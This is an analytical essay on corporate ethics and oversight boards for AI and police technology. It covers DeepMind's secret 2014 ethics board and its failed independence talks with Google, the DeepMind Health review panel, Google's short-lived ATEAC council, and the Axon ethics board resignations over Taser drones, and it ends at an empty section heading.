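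The people involved had conflicting interests. Musk had failed to buy DeepMind the year before and lost his stake in it when Google bought the whole company. At his birthday party that July, he had quarrelled with Page about whether AI would destroy humanity. Page described a future in which people merged with machines and many kinds of intelligence competed until the best won. When Musk objected, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. The two men stopped speaking soon afterwards. Within weeks of the party, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, which led to the founding of OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind, before the end of the year. Hoffman later sat on OpenAI's board.

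The choice of members may have been deliberate. Hassabis hoped to make powerful AI safe by gathering the best developers into a single team, something like the Manhattan Project. Putting Musk, who was rich and worried, on an ethics board could have kept him on DeepMind's side, but it didn't. The *Book review* quotes Mallaby's account, in which Hassabis invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith and they later exploited the briefing "to double-cross him".

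That is close to Hassabis's own view, and it probably overstates the meeting's importance. Musk already distrusted Google's control of the technology, had already fallen out with Page, and would have had reason to start a laboratory even without the briefing. The published accounts don't show that he learned anything at SpaceX that OpenAI needed. Still, any further briefing would have gone to people building or backing a competitor, so it is easy to see why DeepMind did not continue with the same group.

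The board also had very little to do. It seems to have had no sales or uses of DeepMind's technology to rule on, and DeepMind had nothing resembling AGI. Hassabis said in January 2016 that the board's purpose was "currently" to educate its members, and that nothing had happened that would justify an announcement. The members also disagreed about the goal. Page, who represented Google, thought that people should pursue the future Musk feared, so the group could hardly have agreed on a standard for judging a difficult case.

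### Secrecy about the members

Hassabis gave that answer at the press conference where DeepMind announced that AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, had beaten a strong human player. He said the ethics board was "progressing very well" and that its discussions were confidential. A few months later, *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported him saying that DeepMind would probably disclose the members' names "shortly", and described them as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. Hassabis also said that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when they planned experiments, which fits his account of a board that was still being educated.

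Nature World News (2016) reported in December that the ethics board's membership was still unknown and that Suleyman now described the risks it had been meant to address as decades away. When asked what gave Google the right to choose the members without any oversight, Suleyman replied that he had put that question to Page. In January 2017 The Guardian reported that DeepMind had refused for three years to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. A spokesperson said the company was bringing in independent experts from outside AI, who needed a lot of time to get up to speed. By contrast, Lucid.AI, a Texan start-up, had published the names of the six members of its ethics board, and DeepMind itself had named the members of a separate panel for its health projects.

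The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended DeepMind's silence, saying that the board was supposed to deal with long-term issues, so it was probably more important to set it up well than quickly. That is a fair reason for taking time over the appointments, but not a good reason for hiding them, because an anonymous member can resign without embarrassing anyone. Outsiders could not tell whether the board still existed, and its members were still anonymous when Hodson wrote in 2019.

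Hassabis also talked in 2016 about an outside ethics board that several computing companies would share. That year DeepMind helped found the Partnership on AI with Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, and Suleyman became one of its two interim chairs. He said the partnership would complement the internal board, not replace it. The Guardian noted a few months later that the partnership had not done much.

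DeepMind also had informal outside scrutiny from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who visited nearly every week for years. Suleyman thought highly of him but told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure how much effect the visits had, and that they were not a practical way to oversee a company.

### The plan for a "global interest company"

After the first board achieved nothing, DeepMind's leaders tried to change who controlled the company. Mallaby describes a plan for a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (the holding company that became Google's parent in 2015) and three independents.

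If DeepMind's three members and Alphabet's three had each voted together, the three independents would have decided any dispute between them, since either side would have needed two of their votes to reach a majority of five. By the definition used here, the board would not have been external, because six of its nine members would have come from the buyer or a company it owned. The balance would also have depended on DeepMind's members being free to vote against their employer. If Alphabet could have dismissed them or withheld their pay, it might have controlled six votes, enough to win without any of the independents.

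The founders also wanted DeepMind to become what they called a global interest company, which could have dealt with that problem. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the law would have required it to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions, that its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission for AGI, and that it could have spent vast amounts of its income on scientific and social purposes. It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities. Instead of shareholders, such a company has members who promise to pay a small sum if it fails, so nobody can take control of it by buying shares.

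A company without shares appealed to the founders but was a problem for Google, which owned all of DeepMind. In such a company, Google would have had nothing to sell and normally no right to the profits, only whatever contracts and board seats it could negotiate. It had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and had covered its losses ever since.

According to Mallaby, the founders also planned to raise $5 billion elsewhere, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. By 2018 the talks had produced a term sheet, a preliminary and usually non-binding outline of a deal, with $15 billion of funding for DeepMind. The size of that sum, for a laboratory with hardly any outside customers, suggests that the talks were serious. But the term sheet did not lead to the independent company the founders wanted.

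DeepMind's accounts give a rough idea of how long these sums would have lasted. The company lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million, or about $660 million, in 2019. At the 2019 rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered a year and a half of losses, and the full $5 billion about seven and a half years. But the losses were growing by roughly 30% a year. If that had continued, $5 billion would have lasted about four and a half years and $15 billion a little under eight. These estimates are optimistic because DeepMind's income came largely from Alphabet. In 2017 it billed Alphabet companies £54 million, and without that income it might have lost £336 million. The estimates also exclude any compensation to Google for giving up the company.

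An independent DeepMind was therefore affordable for a while, but the plan depended on Google letting it go. In 2013 the founders could have signed with someone else. By this point they owned neither the company nor, probably, the code, and outside money could not buy either unless Google agreed to sell.

DeepMind's founders still had some leverage, because they might leave and take their people with them. Hodson thought that the researchers' loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power, since Google would rather keep them under him than see them leave for Facebook or Apple. AlphaGo's victory over one of the world's best players in 2016 had also brought a lot of good publicity. But Google had leverage over the founders too, because they could collect their earn-outs, which were part of the money from the sale, only if they stayed for a certain time. A source close to DeepMind told Hodson that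 Alphabet had pushed the earn-outs back by two years.

The negotiations themselves may have suited Google, because the founders had a reason to stay and keep working as long as they believed DeepMind was about to become more independent. There is no direct evidence that anyone at Google planned this, and the term sheet counts somewhat against it. But a buyer in Google's position loses little by talking for years, and a seller who has already handed over the company can't pressure the buyer with a deadline.

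### Why Google ended the talks

In late April 2021, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the effort to win a more autonomous structure was over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The Wall Street Journal reported this in May, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* says the Journal's reporter later identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, and notes that the Journal did not mention what became of the board promised in 2014.

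The founders had asked for review by outsiders but got an internal review by Google. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored various structures over the years and that it continued to have "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". Operational autonomy lets DeepMind run its laboratory, but it does not give anyone the right to veto how Alphabet uses what the laboratory makes.

Suleyman and the press give different reasons for Google's decision. Suleyman blames the collapse of an outside advisory council that Google announced in 2019 and closed within days after a public row about one of its members. He told 80,000 Hours that Alphabet's executives saw this and "basically just got cold feet", expecting the same trouble from a global interest company. According to press reports from 2021, the reason was financial. Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense after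 all Google had spent. Singh likewise writes that neither a nonprofit structure nor a partial spin-out made financial sense for a parent company that was still funding an unprofitable unit.

Both explanations are plausible and consistent with the dates. The council collapsed after the term sheet and before the talks ended. But Google did not call off the talks for another two years, which is a long delay if the collapse had made it hesitant. Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019 for a policy job at Google, so he may know less about the final stage of the talks. He had pushed harder than the other founders for an ethics and safety board, so his departure removed its main advocate from DeepMind.

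Hodson described Page as DeepMind's sympathiser at the highest level, but Page gave up running Alphabet in December 2019 and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, took over. Mallaby reports considerable tension between Pichai and Hassabis as early as 2017. DeepMind was also becoming more valuable, which made its founders harder to replace but meant that Google would give up more by agreeing to what they asked for. Google's executives kept saying that the company's future lay in AI, and a buyer who believes this has less reason every year to hand its best laboratory to a board it does not control.

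### Whether the talks were futile

Hassabis and Suleyman both came to regard the talks as futile, according to Mallaby. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he spent a huge part of his ten years at DeepMind trying to build outside oversight into the company, and found it "a pretty painful exercise" because "power doesn't want that". He added that, in a way, DeepMind had never been independent. Asked for a realistic next step, he said he was stuck. He leaned towards having security consultants test AI systems, since they have a commercial reason to keep secrets and can still say publicly whether a company meets a standard. Such an audit would not settle who may buy the system. For most of the larger dangers, he looked to government regulation.

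One alternative to a committee is for people concerned about ethics and safety to stay close to the decisions. Suleyman made this argument for his next company, Inflection AI, which he founded with Hoffman. He said that because Inflection was "at the table" when the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with AI developers, it could help put ethics and safety at the front of the discussion. Hassabis was much closer to the decisions than that. He ran DeepMind for more than twelve years under Google's ownership, and from 2023 he led Google DeepMind, the merged unit that builds Google's main AI models.

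In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he would become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, would run the unit and report to Pichai. Hassabis wrote to staff that he had decided to hand over daily operations to concentrate on "the big picture". Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that the laboratory was losing some of its independence because nobody would succeed Hassabis as chief executive. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

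The engineers were anonymous and some of the staff were already angry with Google, so their reading calls for some caution. Hassabis may well have more influence as chairman than they fear. But his influence always came from a job that Google could redefine, and an ethics board has the same weakness when the company can disband it. His influence also did not keep the technology from the military. Google had agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, a little over a year after it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

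Gemini comes from the unit that DeepMind became, so the reported ban on military use no longer has any practical effect on that work. The ban may have expired or covered only DeepMind's technology from before the merger, someone may have waived it, or it may never have been a contract term. Outsiders cannot tell, and no independent body with a right to complain has come forward. The ban could have had some effect in the early years, but that effect is difficult to separate from the effect of Google's own 2018 pledge, which the company published in response to a backlash over Project Maven, a military contract. No one can show that the ethics board achieved as much as that backlash did.

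This history is not good evidence that ethics committees with real powers fail. Google kept the 2014 board's members secret, and the board had one known meeting and made no known decisions. No one has reported that it saw a draft contract, and Google never had to choose between obeying it and overruling it. Even on Hodson's account, the board's binding power began only with AGI, so it had none over earlier products and contracts.

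The founders knew that the board needed enforceable powers, but they could not get them. They asked for years, with famous results and at least $1 billion in pledges behind them, and Google refused. Their case is fairly strong evidence that a seller cannot get binding power over a buyer after the sale. It is much less clear whether Google would have granted it in 2013. With Facebook still bidding, Google might have agreed, perhaps at a lower price. It might also have let DeepMind go, leaving the founders to choose between taking Facebook's money without conditions, accepting Musk's bid and raising more funds.

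Binding power would not have fixed the board that met at SpaceX either. Musk could have used a veto over DeepMind's technology against Google, which had outbid him, while he built a competitor. Google would have had a better reason to refuse such a board than the objections it raised in 2021. Before they signed, the founders needed to settle the board's membership as well as its powers, including a rule that members with a stake in a rival must leave. As far as anyone has reported, they left the choice of members until after Google owned the company.

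## Two Google panels of outsiders that were closed

While DeepMind's founders negotiated privately with Google over their own board, a panel of outsiders was reviewing DeepMind's health business and publishing its findings. The panel ended when Google absorbed that business. In 2019 Google announced another group of outsiders, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, and shut it down nine days later. Both groups are much better documented publicly than the 2014 ethics board.

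### The reviewers at DeepMind Health

DeepMind Health made software for British hospitals. When it started in February 2016, DeepMind announced an Independent Review Panel to oversee it. Suleyman chose the nine members, none of whom he had known beforehand. He wanted experts in fields such as clinical outcomes who "could be angry and critical". The members included the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament whom the others elected as chair.

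The members had unusual freedom. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) wrote that they had signed no non-disclosure agreements, set their own agenda and could talk to the press whenever they liked. Their only duty was to publish a report every year. They read DeepMind's hospital contracts without redactions, and Quartz reported that they also had special access to its technical systems and staff. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and for outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to raise the budget.

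At first the members worked unpaid to show their independence, but they soon decided this could not last. The second report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), set out new terms, including a fee of £6,157 a year. Members also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. The panel was still external by the definition used here, but DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new members, so the company could have made the panel friendlier over time by turning down critical candidates.

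The reviewers used part of their budget to hire a security firm to examine the code, the app and the data centre. The firm found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity, and the panel published the results in full. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, Huppert recalls asking Microsoft's health business whether it would agree to the same scrutiny. It told him it didn't need to, because it knew its software was secure.

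DeepMind changed its main product, a phone app called Streams, partly in response to the panel's experts. Streams warned doctors and nurses when a blood test suggested acute kidney injury (sudden damage to the kidneys). Clinicians used one button to indicate whether they would see a patient. The experts thought a yes or no could be ambiguous, and DeepMind replaced the button with three options. It also worked on a warning for lost signal, and it continued to publish its hospital contracts, as the panel had recommended.

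DeepMind was less responsive when the panel asked about misuse. The reviewers noticed that a hospital could use the app's records to measure how quickly individual clinicians responded to alerts, and they asked DeepMind to consider what this meant for staff management. DeepMind replied that it had not designed Streams for that purpose, but a hospital might still have used the records that way. A committee with binding power could have asked for a use restriction in the contract, while this panel could only raise the matter again.

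### The Royal Free patient records

In October and November 2015, before the panel existed, the Royal Free hospital trust in London sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to test Streams. The original agreement was with Google UK, which did little to reassure people who feared that Google would get their medical histories. New Scientist criticised the arrangement in April 2016, and the Royal Free signed a new agreement with DeepMind that November.

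In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by providing the records for testing. The panel published its first report the same week. It had commissioned a legal opinion, which concluded that DeepMind was only a "data processor", meaning that it handled the records on the hospital's behalf. The opinion found no evidence that DeepMind had breached its contract or patients' confidence. The panel therefore left the legality of the transfer to the Royal Free and the regulator. The only concern it stated about the agreement was that the original version, which DeepMind had already replaced, had been unclear.

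This was a rather narrow response from reviewers who were free to look at anything. They could have asked whether a company should accept the records of 1.6 million people to test a kidney app, even if the hospital was legally responsible for sending them. DeepMind went further than the panel's report when it responded to the ruling. It admitted that it had underestimated both the rules on patient data and the public's fears about a technology company in health care, and added, "We got that wrong". The panel had some reason for caution, since the regulator was still investigating when the report was written and the reviewers had no authority over the Royal Free.

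### The 2018 report and Brin's objection

In June 2018 the panel was bolder. It asked whether Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, could order DeepMind Health to break its promises, and whether a new chief executive could drop them. The law would still apply, but many of these commitments went beyond it. The panel encouraged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from Alphabet and to specify what data it could ever transfer to other parts of the group. It also questioned a promise on the unit's website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", because a breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud.

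A panel that DeepMind paid for was now demanding in public much the same thing that its founders were seeking in private.

According to Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Sergey Brin objected to outside oversight because people who are given a platform will use it for their own ends. The worry is reasonable, because a reviewer is more likely to get on the news by attacking a famous company than by finding its data centre in good order. A company that lets critics in could therefore end up with a worse reputation than a competitor that keeps them out. Huppert's experience partly supports this. He says journalists sometimes overemphasised the panel's criticisms because they were used to sanitised reports and suspected that the real problems were worse.

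But public criticism is also the reason to have independent reviewers. If they only praise the company, or criticize it only in private, a hospital learns nothing from their approval. Suleyman wrote in the first report that DeepMind needed people "to yell at us".

The panel's two reports mostly support this reply. In 2017 the reviewers could have drawn publicity by blaming DeepMind for the Royal Free affair, but they published a legal opinion that largely cleared the company. In 2018 they criticised the link with Alphabet, but in the same chapter they wrote that they did not believe DeepMind Health had a hidden agenda, and explained that many large companies chose Google's cloud for its security. Their criticism of Alphabet was also relevant to their job, because hospitals and patients were relying on promises that Alphabet might be able to cancel.

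Brin could point to the twelve principles in the second report. Under these, a health technology company should pay the living wage, obey the spirit of tax law and avoid excessive profits from the public sector. The panel made "no apology" for wanting other companies to raise their standards too. An executive might fairly question whether the living wage is relevant to a kidney app. But DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it by these principles, and the reviewers gained little personally from writing them.

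### How the panel ended

Five months after the second report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, which could take the app to far more hospitals around the world. They said patient data would remain under the hospitals' strict control, but did not mention the panel. DeepMind confirmed separately that it would scrap the panel, at least in its existing form. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, the company said the panel focused too much on Britain to suit an international business.

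The privacy lawyer Julia Powles called Google's takeover of Streams an "atrocious breach of trust", according to The Independent's *Google takeover of NHS-linked health app is 'totally unacceptable', privacy lawyer says*. DeepMind had promised that patient data would never be linked with Google's products, and Streams was now becoming a Google product. As long as the hospitals kept control of the data, she had a stronger case about the spirit of that promise than about the data itself.

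Google could have set up an international panel, and it had reportedly discussed restructuring the old one. By April 2019 it seemed to have dropped that plan, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. Huppert says neither Google Health nor the research teams that stayed with DeepMind adopted anything equivalent.

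There is no evidence that Google closed the panel to punish it for the 2018 report, and the reorganisation had an obvious commercial purpose. But the panel had warned that the owner might cancel DeepMind Health's voluntary commitments, one of which was the panel itself. Its members had only a pledge with DeepMind, which gave them no right to continue under Google.

The reviewers may also have had little warning of the closure. Huppert writes that they could ask about anything inside DeepMind Health, but that nobody could tell them what was happening at Alphabet, which decided their future, because they had signed no confidentiality agreements. Not signing had left them free to publish. A committee that reviews sales could have the same problem, since buyers usually want their negotiations kept secret. It might accept confidentiality for a fixed period, or let one or two members sign an agreement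 on behalf of the rest.

Huppert calls the results "a mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved DeepMind Health in several ways, some of which lasted, but failed to show the public that the company deserved its trust.

### The council that never met

On March 26, 2019, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced a council of eight outsiders in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The council was to consider the hardest questions that arose under Google's 2018 AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned four meetings that year, starting in April, and a published summary of the discussions. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), Walker said the council could review projects and report on whether they broke the principles,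 but had no power to veto a project.

Five members, including the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, were academics working on subjects such as privacy, mathematics, language processing and digital ethics. The others were William Burns, a retired American diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Some AI experts immediately objected to Gibbens and James. Gibbens seemed a tactless choice so soon after the backlash over Project Maven, which had involved analysing drone footage.

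The campaign against James was much larger. On April 1 a group of employees published an open letter demanding her removal and describing her as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reported. They argued that Google was endorsing her views by appointing her. They also wrote that because the harms of AI fall unevenly, people from vulnerable communities should be at the centre of decisions about it. The letter eventually had 2,476 signatures from staff, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019).

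Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, had already resigned, saying he did not think the council was the right forum for him. Google ended the council on April 4. In a note added to Walker's announcement, Google said the council could not function as the company wanted "in the current environment".

### Why it failed

In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) argues against the protesters. Google told her that it had looked for people who knew things its staff didn't, who would say exactly what they thought, and who could still listen to each other and change their minds. She spoke to the members she didn't know, or asked people in their fields about them, and concluded that Google had put together the council it wanted. The members were going to spend a whole day testing a draft policy on face recognition, a technology that seemed to disturb the Google staff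 she spoke to. If 2,476 employees can get a council closed because of one conservative member, Google may find it impossible to appoint one with a real range of political views.

Bryson believes that everyone, including the communities the protesters wanted to protect, was less safe without that meeting. This seems exaggerated. Google had already decided not to supply face recognition because of the risk of misuse, so the policy would probably not have allowed anything dangerous in the following weeks. She is more convincing when she says Google lost well-informed criticism it could not have got from its own staff.

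Critics of Google thought the council was badly designed from the start. Piper (2019), in *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, called membership an unpaid and "toothless" position, and argued that four meetings were too few for anyone to understand everything Google was doing. Google had also consulted so little about the membership that even Bryson learned who her colleagues were from an email. Bryson replies that Google never called the council an ethics board or meant it to control the company. By her account, Google broke no promise, but the council would have had only advisory power.

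The DeepMind Health panel also met about four times a year but understood its subject fairly well, which weakens Piper's point about the four meetings. The panel managed this because it could pay experts to investigate between meetings and had only one small business to cover. Google's announcement mentioned no such budget, and the council was supposed to advise on AI across the whole company.

The row over James explains why the council ended when it did, but Google could give it up so easily because the council lacked power. Google could have removed James, as the protesters had asked, or kept her and explained why. Bryson, quoted in a Forbes headline, said Google "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves". If Google had needed the council's approval for its projects, it would have had to try harder to save the council.

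### Choosing members whom the public accepts

However, people care more about who sits on a committee when it has more power. Employees who objected to James giving advice would have objected even more to her having a vote on what Google could sell.

Suleyman chose his reviewers no more democratically than Google did, and the panel itself called his method "ad hoc". Yet it caused no comparable revolt, probably because the panel's job was narrower. People with very different politics can agree that a panel on hospital software needs someone who understands patient safety. A council that considers face recognition and military work must make moral judgements that divide the public, so expertise alone does not settle who belongs on it. Even the health panel did not fully solve this problem, and Huppert asks why the public should have accepted its members as "appropriate proxies".

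Google could have avoided some of the trouble by publishing a list of candidates and inviting objections before appointing anyone. The complaints about James and Gibbens appeared on the day of the announcement, so even a week of consultation would probably have revealed them. Google could also have let outside organisations, including conservative ones and groups representing people at risk, nominate members. That would have made it easier to say that a seat on the council was not an endorsement.

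Neither method would satisfy everyone, because some employees would reject any member with James's views and many conservatives would distrust a council that excluded them. In a way, the protesters shared Brin's worry about giving outsiders a platform, though they objected to a different outsider. A company that wants a committee to last has to decide in advance which objections it will accept and defend the members it keeps.

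### What either group could have done about a sale

The health panel reviewed a business with real customers. Suppose a hospital had asked DeepMind for a version of Streams that ranked nurses by how quickly they answered alerts. The reviewers could have read the contract, hired an employment lawyer and told the newspapers, but they could not have prevented DeepMind from signing. Their reports do not mention a right to see contracts before signature. Hospitals need the trust of their staff and patients, so the publicity might have stopped the plan. It would have had less effect on a customer such as an intelligence agency.

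The panel had even less influence over the move of Streams to Google, which was the closest thing in this case to a sale of the developer. The hospitals, as customers, had the binding power over this product that the panel lacked. DeepMind said that all decisions about the use of patient data remained with the hospitals, so a hospital could in principle have refused to let its records go to Google.

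Google's council would probably have met too late to affect an individual deal. If a police force had asked for face recognition in May 2019, the members might have had to wait until the summer for their next meeting, and Google could have signed by then. The announcement didn't oblige Google to tell them about the request. The council could have had more influence in April, when it was due to examine the policy that staff would apply to such requests. If it had publicly backed Google's refusal to supply the technology, it would have been harder for the company to reverse that decision for a large customer. Google could also have used the council's approval to justify a looser policy.

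## Axon's ethics board and the sale of police technology

Google closed its advisory council before its first meeting. Axon Enterprise, an Arizona company that sells weapons, cameras and software to police, worked with an outside ethics board for four years and often followed its advice. Axon then overrode the board on a product that chief executive Rick Smith had wanted for years.

### What Axon sells and what it promised

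Axon was called Taser, after its electric stun weapon, until 2017. About 94% of American police agencies issue Tasers, and Axon is also the country's largest producer of body cameras, according to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by former members of its ethics board. Axon also runs a platform that police forces use to manage digital evidence. A force that gets all of this from one supplier cannot easily switch, and some buyers don't ask for rival bids. Toronto, for example, signed a non-competitive contract with Axon in late 2025 (Azizi Kashi, *U.S.-based companies lobby police departments across Canada about body cameras*, 2026). Axon was therefore probably in a better position than most sellers to insist on conditions.

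Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018 to advise on new AI products for policing, "not to formally approve" them, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The eleven members at that time included computer scientists, lawyers, civil liberties advocates and people from law enforcement. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested others. The board was external by the definition used here, although Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, and his staff sat in on its meetings.

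Each board member could collect $15,000 a year, from a $5,000 fee and $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Some refused the money for meetings or gave it away. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that organised the meetings and helped to write the report. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, was also a member of the board.

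Unlike the reviewers at DeepMind Health, Axon's board members signed non-disclosure agreements. They could criticise a product once Axon had made it public, but had to keep quiet about products still in development or dropped before release. In return, they learned of Axon's plans early. Axon also committed in writing to let the board discuss any new police technology with substantial ethical risks while the company was still considering it, and to consult the board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. These commitments covered only products, so they gave the board no say over a sale to a particular police force.

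More than 40 civil rights and other groups objected to Axon's plans around the time of the board's first meeting, as Segarra reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (2018). In an open letter, they asked Axon to rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras and to write contracts that would let it withdraw products from police forces that misused them. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join the board, some partly because of the non-disclosure agreements. In early meetings, Axon said it could not dictate how customers used its products or patrol misuse. The board replied that Axon already controlled some uses through design, and urged it to build products that were hard to misuse and easy to audit.

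### Face recognition and number plates

The board's first report, published in June 2019, was mainly about face matching, in which software identifies a person by comparing their face with a database. The members concluded that it was not reliable enough for body cameras and performed worse on women, young people and people of colour. They did not want Axon to sell it until it became far more accurate and worked equally well for every group. Even then, they said, no police force should adopt it without an open, democratic process.

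Axon's ethics board distrusted single figures such as "99% accurate", because results depend heavily on lighting, distance and movement. It preferred separate figures for how often the software wrongly matches a stranger and how often it misses someone it should find. Suppose 50 officers each film 200 strangers a day, and the software wrongly matches one stranger in a thousand to a name on a wanted list. The force would get ten false matches a day, and each could lead an officer who expects trouble to approach an innocent person. A stricter setting would reduce these errors but miss more wanted people. In a search for a missing person, the police might reasonably accept more false matches.

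The board also refused to endorse any face recognition tool that customers could fully customise. It wanted Axon to restrict the software's uses at the time of sale, because a police force that bought it for one purpose could easily use it for another.

Smith accepted the main recommendation. He said in a statement, quoted in Complex's *Taser company Axon isn't down with cops using facial recognition tech*, that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". Axon's decision applied to every customer, whereas Microsoft had turned down one police agency that wanted face recognition.

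This was the board's best-known success, but Axon gave up little. The company had told the board that none of its staff were working on a face matching product. Smith cited technological limitations as well as ethical reasons, so Axon might well have waited anyway. The board clearly added a public explanation and a set of conditions that critics could later hold Axon to.

Axon had much more to lose over number-plate readers, cameras that identify passing cars and check them against lists of wanted vehicles. Early models cost nearly $25,000 per vehicle, but Axon planned to build the technology into ordinary dashboard cameras, so a force could put it in every patrol car. In its *Second Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (October 2019), the board declined to endorse Axon's entry into the market. It feared that competing vendors would offer ever more surveillance, and called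 for government regulation. Its 15 recommendations included keeping data for the shortest workable period, letting cities switch off immigration alerts, and requiring officers to check a plate by eye before stopping a car.

Axon announced the new camera on the day the report came out, according to Gizmodo's *Axon Brings License Plate Recognition to Cops' Dash Cams*. The board therefore had no visible effect on whether Axon sold plate readers, but it did affect their design. After further meetings in 2020, Axon agreed to nearly all of the board's recommendations for the camera, as described in the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. It also disconnected a feature that let members of the public send social media posts to the police as evidence. That is better evidence of influence than the face recognition decision, since Axon had already developed the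 feature. (Both accounts come from the organisation that staffed the board, which had some interest in showing that the work was worthwhile.)

### A year of work on an armed drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about its plan for a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. The members formed a subcommittee, spent about a year on the proposal, and narrowed it to the use they considered most persuasive. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so an officer facing someone with a weapon may instead shoot them with a gun from further away. A drone could carry the Taser closer while the officer stayed back.

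The board designed the safest trial it could think of before voting on whether Axon should run it. A supervisor would have to confirm that each use was lawful before the drone's weapon could fire. The drone would film every incident, and the public would get redacted footage. Nearly all the members wanted elected representatives to authorise the trial before it began. Axon would vet its customers and disable the equipment of any force that misused it. Axon was willing to implement safeguards.

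In May 2022 the board still voted eight to four against the trial. The four who supported it pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. They thought the safeguards were strong enough to try the drone in a few cities.

The board's majority took the possible benefit seriously but doubted that police forces would follow the rules. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and many already have rules on Tasers that officers break. Courts often shield officers from lawsuits, and when officers do lose, their employers nearly always pay. Vetting customers would not fully solve this, because a force that passes the check can later hire officers fired by other forces. In Florida, according to research the board cited, nearly 1,100 previously fired officers were working for police agencies in an average year.

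Research on Tasers was mixed. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers got Tasers, and shootings did not fall, though incidents decreased after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but the weapons were not assigned at random, so more aggressive officers may have volunteered for them.

The majority's argument is a problem for any seller that relies on use restrictions, because a developer can write careful terms and still sell to an organisation that does not enforce its own rules. A technical lock, such as the supervisor's confirmation, would help more than a written policy, but supervisors work for the same force and may not enforce the rules either.

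### The announcement and the resignations

In late May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was about to announce Taser drones for schools. The board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). The board had discussed school shootings only briefly and had never evaluated drones as a response to them. Friedman says he "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

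Smith announced the plan on June 2. The drones would be stored in school ceilings until launched by a remote pilot, who would use live video from cameras in the building. Axon mentioned the board's opposition about 1,200 words into its press release, and after widespread criticism it also published the board's full condemnation. The members doubted this would work because mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser's darts, and they close doors behind them. Axon suggested cutting openings in the doors. Several members also expected schools to use the cameras for everyday discipline.

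Nine members resigned on June 6. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they acknowledged that they had always been advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but wrote that this time it had bypassed its commitment to consult them. The Record reported in *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that one of the nine, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the police trial. She found the school plan "fanciful" and was not resigning over a lost vote.

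Sources differ on how many members the board had. *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), a Policing Project press release, gave the number as 13, but the former members wrote in 2023 that nine of twelve had resigned. Twelve is more likely, because it matches the eight-to-four vote and comes from the members' later account.

Axon then paused the project. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* dates the pause to the Monday of the resignations, but Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*, dates it to the Sunday. On either date, Smith already knew that members were leaving when he paused the work, because in his statement on the pause he regretted that some had chosen to withdraw.

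### Smith's reasons

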